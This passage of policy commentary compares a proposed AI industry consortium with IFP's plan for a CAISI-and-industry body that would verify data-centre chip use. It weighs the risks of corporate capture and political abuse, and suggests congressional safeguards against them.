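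IFP wrote these criteria for policies on automated AI research, but they are also useful for judging Pham's consortium. Faster grid connections would be worth having whatever happens to AI research, and they would help existing AI spread. The consortium does worse on misuse, because a board with a company majority could concentrate power in the way IFP fears. Pentagon oversight could also put cautious companies at a disadvantage.

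IFP proposes its own consortium, which CAISI and industry would lead together. It would develop ways to check how a data centre uses its chips, so that companies or countries could verify that others were keeping an agreement. Much of the work would be grants, test clusters and prizes. A prize for a precisely defined problem is hard to steer towards a friend, since other experts can test the winning solution. Companies would also have less reason to capture this consortium, because it would not control the compute they need to train frontier models.

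The greater danger in IFP's plan is political. An official with a grudge against a company could learn its secrets, stop its safety funding and restrict its exports through one department. CAISI would place staff inside AI companies, pay for some of their safety work and advise on export controls, with a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. IFP would keep it in the Commerce Department, which also issues export licences, because the department already employs many of the government's chip and AI specialists. Congress could lower the risk of such abuse by forbidding CAISI to share what its staff learn inside companies for purposes other than safety and security, and by making it give an inspector general written reasons whenever it recommends action against a single company.
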